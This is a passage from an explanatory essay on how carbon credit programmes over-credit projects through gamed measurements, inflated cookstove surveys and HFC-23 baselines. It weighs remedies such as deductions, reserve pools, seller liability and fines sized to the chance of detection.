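credited gain = 1.5 + 0.61 × (signal − 1.7)

A farm that gained 2.5 tonnes without gaming the measurement is credited with only 1.99. Over 10,000 hectares, its developer loses nearly 19,000 credits, worth about $560,000. A farm that gained 0.5 tonnes and gamed the measurement by the average amount is credited with 0.89.

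The calculation assumes that both farms stay in the programme, but the developer of the better one might leave, while more developers with weak projects would join. The average gain would then fall below 1.5, making the fixed part of the rule too generous. A programme could reduce this problem by offering a higher b to developers who accept independent random sampling, because their signal is harder to game.

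Whoever sets the credits and penalties would also need to know how much gaming ability varies. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) estimates this for individuals by rewarding particular behaviours in some weeks and checking whether each person manipulates them more or less than predicted. A carbon programme could offer randomly chosen farms a higher b, then send an independent crew to measure all of them.

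### The factories that made more waste gas

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under United Nations schemes, factories could earn credits by destroying it.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste (invented figures). If its managers let the waste rise to 300 tonnes and destroy all of it, the factory earns over a million extra credits a year without reducing emissions any further. This can happen even if the incinerator's meter is perfectly accurate, because the factory has gamed the baseline by producing gas it wouldn't have produced without the credits.

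Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that waste gas production at the Russian plants rose to unprecedented levels once the plants could earn credits from the extra gas. A programme can prevent this by capping the amount of waste gas per tonne of refrigerant that earns credits, so that plants gain nothing by producing more than the cap.

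### Cookstoves and the people who say they use them

Cookstove credits depend on several estimates multiplied together. In simplified form,

credits = stoves in use × wood saved per stove × share of that wood that wouldn't grow back × emissions per tonne of wood

*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) recalculated the credits for 51 projects in 25 countries. The projects had generated 26.7 million credits but cut emissions by only an estimated 2.9 million tonnes, which is over-crediting by a factor of 9.2 (95% range 7.0 to 11.5).

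No single estimate accounts for most of the excess. The largest contribution, a factor of 1.7, came from overstating the share of wood that wouldn't grow back. Overstated stove use was another cause:

| | Projects' surveys | Published research |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% |
| Meals also using the old stove | 2% | 68% |

Under one widely used method, interviewers ask households whether they used the new stove in the past week or month. If a household says yes, the developer can earn credits as if the household used it all the time for a year or two, with a discount if the household also admits to using the old stove. The developer hires the interviewers, and people tend to tell interviewers what they think they want to hear, so the figure can be too high even if nobody lies on purpose. Developers' choices also added to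 the excess. Better estimates of wood regrowth had been available for eight years, but every project used higher ones.

The same concern applies to the first credits the United Nations has approved under the Paris Agreement's new market. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that fighting in the country has at times left auditors relying on a few Zoom interviews. The project has issued credits for nearly 650,000 tonnes. The South Korean foundation that runs it says its local staff monitor the stoves robustly and that the UN approved the remote audits. The UN body that supervises the credits will consider the complaints in February 2027.

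### The developers' objections

Developers objected to comparing their projects with academic studies of stoves that earned no credits. SustainCERT's *Ensuring the credibility of clean cookstoves carbon credits* (2024) quotes Nick Marshall, who spoke for a developers' association and argued that carbon projects get higher usage because they lose their income if people stop cooking on the stoves. That would be a good argument if income depended on measured use, but under the survey methods it depends on what households report. Gill-Wiehl replied that the studies covered similar settings and that high usage is hard to achieve.

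Gold Standard, the programme behind several of the methods, says its projects save 2.4 to 3.2 tonnes per stove a year, in line with published research. Some of the studies it cites report savings that large, but another reports 7.5 tonnes over five years, or 1.5 a year. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate roughly 0.4 tonnes a year for an improved wood stove under Gold Standard's main method and 2.6 for a metered stove that burns pellets. Gold Standard also notes that experts still disagree about how much wood grows back, and that it tightened its methods in 2021.

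Verra's *Statement on new cookstoves study* (2024) points out that the study examined only methods from Gold Standard and an older UN scheme. Verra had stopped registering projects that relied solely on the UN method with the worst result.

The most useful challenge is *Aligning science and practice in evaluations of cookstove carbon projects*, which reran the analysis with different assumptions that it describes as equally consistent with the science. The estimated over-crediting fell by half, and a fifth of the projects showed no clear evidence of any. The factor of 9.2 is therefore uncertain, but over-crediting was still a serious problem for the sector as a whole.

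### What a meter does and doesn't fix

Gold Standard's metered method tracks fuel use through meters or sales records instead of surveys. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate that it over-credits by a factor of 1.5, with a range of 0.6 to 2.4, which includes accurate crediting (a factor of 1). This is encouraging, but the estimate is based on three projects, and the researchers accepted the projects' metered usage without correction.

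Developers are starting to use the method. Trellis' *Cookstoves with SIM cards are reviving a contested carbon credit* reports that Gold Standard approved an initial 1,600 credits for a project in Bangladesh whose electric stoves send usage data to an outside verifier.

A meter records how much energy the new stove used, but it can't show whether the household also lit a wood fire. The method assumes that the same energy would otherwise have come from the old stove, so extra cooking also earns credits. If a developer paid households for every hour of use, some might leave an electric stove running with nothing on it. That would repeat the HFC-23 problem on a small scale. A limit on credited energy per person would contain the problem, and occasionally weighing the household's woodpile could show whether wood use had fallen.

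### Results across project types

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects account for about a fifth of all credits issued, or nearly a billion tonnes. Their overall estimate was the figure of less than 16% quoted earlier, but the share of real reductions varied widely between project types:

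| Project type | Share of credits backed by real reductions |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction found |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction found |

The cookstove figure corresponds to about ninefold over-crediting. Gill-Wiehl and Haya co-wrote the review, so it isn't independent confirmation of their earlier result.

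HFC-23 has the best result in the table even though it is the best-known case of gaming. Factories destroyed a lot of gas that they would otherwise have released, and the extra waste gas they produced cancelled only part of the benefit. Wind farms have very accurate meters, but credits for a wind farm that would have been built anyway represent no real reduction in emissions. The size of the reward for gaming the measurement therefore isn't a reliable guide to how bad the credits are.

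### What each remedy does to an inflated claim

Cabiyo and Field (2025), in *Embracing imperfection*, argue that carbon markets should expect some credits to prove wrong and prepare for it. Buyers currently have no widespread recourse, so over-crediting usually leads to higher emissions. The paper discloses that Cabiyo works for Carbon Direct, which would benefit from a healthier market.

In the earlier example, the developer claimed 89,100 credits for the farm by choosing the best of 20 specifications. The farm had earned 55,000, and a random check estimated 56,100. The table shows the effect of several remedies.

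| Remedy | Unearned credits left uncovered | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34,100 | The climate |
| 10% deduction | 25,190 | Mostly the climate |
| Adjustment to the random check | 1,100 | The developer loses the excess |
| Reserve pool | None, if the pool's credits are real | Every project that contributes |
| Cash insurance | 34,100, until somebody buys replacements | The insurer |
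| Seller liability | None, if the seller can pay | The developer |
| Ban | None | Everyone who would have gained from the real 55,000 |

Cabiyo and Field say that uncertainty deductions are often 10% or less and that developers can't recover them if later evidence supports the original claim. An honest developer on the example farm would lose 5,500 credits. Cancelling the inflated claim would take a 38% deduction, and a developer who expected one could search more specifications to make up for it. A deduction also reduces every project's credits by the same share, whereas a flatter rule can leave the average project's credits unchanged.

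Adjustment works better because it uses new evidence. Cabiyo and Field propose issuing a cautious number of credits at first and releasing more as uncertainty falls. If the programme initially issued 60% of the credits claimed, the developer with the inflated claim would get 53,460, then 2,640 more after the random check. An honest developer would get 33,000 and wait for the other 22,000, worth $660,000, and that delay could make the project hard to finance.

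The simplest adjustment Cabiyo and Field suggest is to cancel credits that the newest rules wouldn't have produced. This would correct outdated assumptions, but not errors that remain in the new rules. Programmes that earn a fee on each credit also have a reason to delay stricter rules. Brokers have started recalculating credits themselves, but nobody independently audits the results. *Improving Carbon Credit Markets*, the Brookings Institution's 2026 paper, recommends that policymakers support systematic evaluation after programmes issue credits and require public data on projects and transactions.

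Developers may also learn how a programme revises its rules. Simulated firms in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) exploited the edges of fixed rules, whether precise or vague. Rules that adapted to signs of gaming reduced violations, but according to the paper, firms can game frequent revisions too. Adjusting credits using new, randomly sampled measurements should be safer than adjusting them by a predictable formula.

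Reserve pools already protect buyers when stored carbon escapes, for example in a forest fire. Projects contribute roughly 10 to 20% of the credits they generate to Verra's pool, which holds credits for more than 70 million tonnes. Cabiyo and Field propose a similar pool for miscalculated credits. It could cover occasional errors, but not a bias shared by most projects. If only 11 of every 100 cookstove credits are real, a pool that takes 20 of the 100 will contain about two real ones, while about 71 of the 80 sold to buyers will need replacing. A shared pool also weakens the incentive to be accurate. With 100 equal contributors, a developer who causes a loss bears 1% of it, unless the programme requires riskier projects to contribute more.

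An insurer would have a reason to examine the model before setting a premium, but few insurers cover credit quality yet. Cabiyo and Field note that the long time horizons and high uncertainty deter them. Making the seller liable assigns the cost of an error to the right party, but it only works if the company still exists when somebody finds the error. A programme can hold back part of the payment to cover errors found after the seller has closed.

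Banning credits is the bluntest option. Carbon Market Watch's *Recipe for Greenwashing* (2025) reports that international credits caused oversupply and low carbon prices in the EU's emissions trading system, and that the EU had excluded them by 2021. South Korea's market still accepted such credits, and cookstoves were their largest source. So a ban in one market may still let developers sell the same credits in another.

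### How large a fine has to be

Most remedies only take back the excess, and only if somebody finds it. A developer who expects to lose nothing else still gains on average from overstating. Suppose the chance of getting caught is q, and a developer who is caught forfeits the gain and pays a fine. Overstating stops paying when

fine = gain × (1 − q) / q

If the chance of being caught is 5%, the fine must be 19 times the gain. The example farm's excess of about 34,000 tonnes is worth just over $1 million, so the fine would have to be about $19.5 million.

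| Chance of getting caught | Fine, as a multiple of the gain | Fine for the example farm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | $19.5 million |
| 10% | 9 | $9.2 million |
| 20% | 4 | $4.1 million |
| 50% | 1 | $1.0 million |

The farm's real credits are worth only $1.65 million, so few developers could pay the largest fine. If the company has $2 million in assets, a fine above that amount deters it no further, and the programme needs about a one-in-three chance of catching the overstatement. More frequent checks therefore usually work better than bigger fines. *Optimal monitoring of credit-based emissions trading under asymmetric information* finds that the best frequency of spot checks often changes abruptly as costs and penalties change, so a programme can't assume that adding a few checks each year is right.

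Actual penalties have been much smaller. C-Quest, a cookstove developer, settled a US fraud case in 2024. Mondaq's *CFTC, DOJ and SEC announce first coordinated action* reports that it agreed to cancel or retire 6 million fraudulent credits and pay $1 million, or about 17 cents per credit. C-Quest also admitted raising $250 million from investors with misleading documents, according to JD Supra's *CFTC, SEC and SDNY Break New Ground*, but the securities regulator imposed no penalty because the company had cooperated and taken corrective action.

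The CFTC (2024), the US commodities regulator, also reduced its penalty in return for cooperation. Leniency can be worthwhile if it encourages companies to confess. If it raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, the fine needed to deter cheating would fall from 19 times the gain to four times. Prosecutors also charged former executives, and the prospect of prison may deter people who know their company could never pay a $19.5 million fine.

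Large automatic penalties are unfair when the measurement is noisy. Song, Rolandi and colleagues calculated the deposit a landowner would have to risk under their soil method, which wrongly flags an honest landowner 5% of the time and detects a 20% manipulation only 7.7% of the time. The deposit would have to be $17,785 to deter a gain of $483, or 36.8 times the gain. An honest landowner would lose an average of about $890 a round to false accusations, a fifth of the landowner's earnings of $4,269.

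A programme is fairer if it decides on corrections and fines separately. It can correct every measured error, upwards or downwards, without accusing anyone, and reserve fines for cases where it has evidence of deception, such as invented cores or hidden test results.

### Keeping honest small projects in the market

Strict rules have fixed costs, which are hardest for small developers to bear. Random sampling, for example, takes a much larger share of a small farm's credits than of a large farm's. Meters, insurance and deposits have the same effect.

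The people who lose out can be very poor in the case of cookstoves. ABC News' *Carbon credit financing emerges as Africa's biggest bet for expanding clean cooking* (2026) describes how credit income makes cleaner stoves affordable for millions of low-income households. Molly Brown of the stove company BURN told SustainCERT that the company reached thousands of homes a year before it had carbon income and millions afterwards.

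Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the voluntary market to fund only stoves clean enough to meet World Health Organization standards. The Quantum Commodity Intelligence opinion piece *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector* agrees that many projects over-credit and that methods should use cautious estimates, but objects that this restriction would leave the poorest behind. The objection is reasonable, because whether a stove is clean enough for health and whether its developer counts emissions correctly are separate questions.

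Lax rules hurt honest developers too. Berkouwer and Dean point out that makers of good stoves can't set themselves apart from makers of bad ones, so they share their poor reputation and struggle to attract funding.

Low default values can keep small projects in the market without trusting their surveys. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues would let developers use cautious figures from published research, at no cost, instead of buying meters or running better surveys. The default has to be well below average, because developers will choose whichever option pays more. Suppose households in one project cook 32% of their meals on the new stove and those in another cook 72%. If the default is the average, 52%, the first developer will take it and the second will install meters. The programme will then credit an average of 62%, or 19% too much. With a default of 30%, the first developer would be slightly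 underpaid but could stay in the market, and would have a reason to buy meters once usage rose enough for the extra credits to cover the cost.
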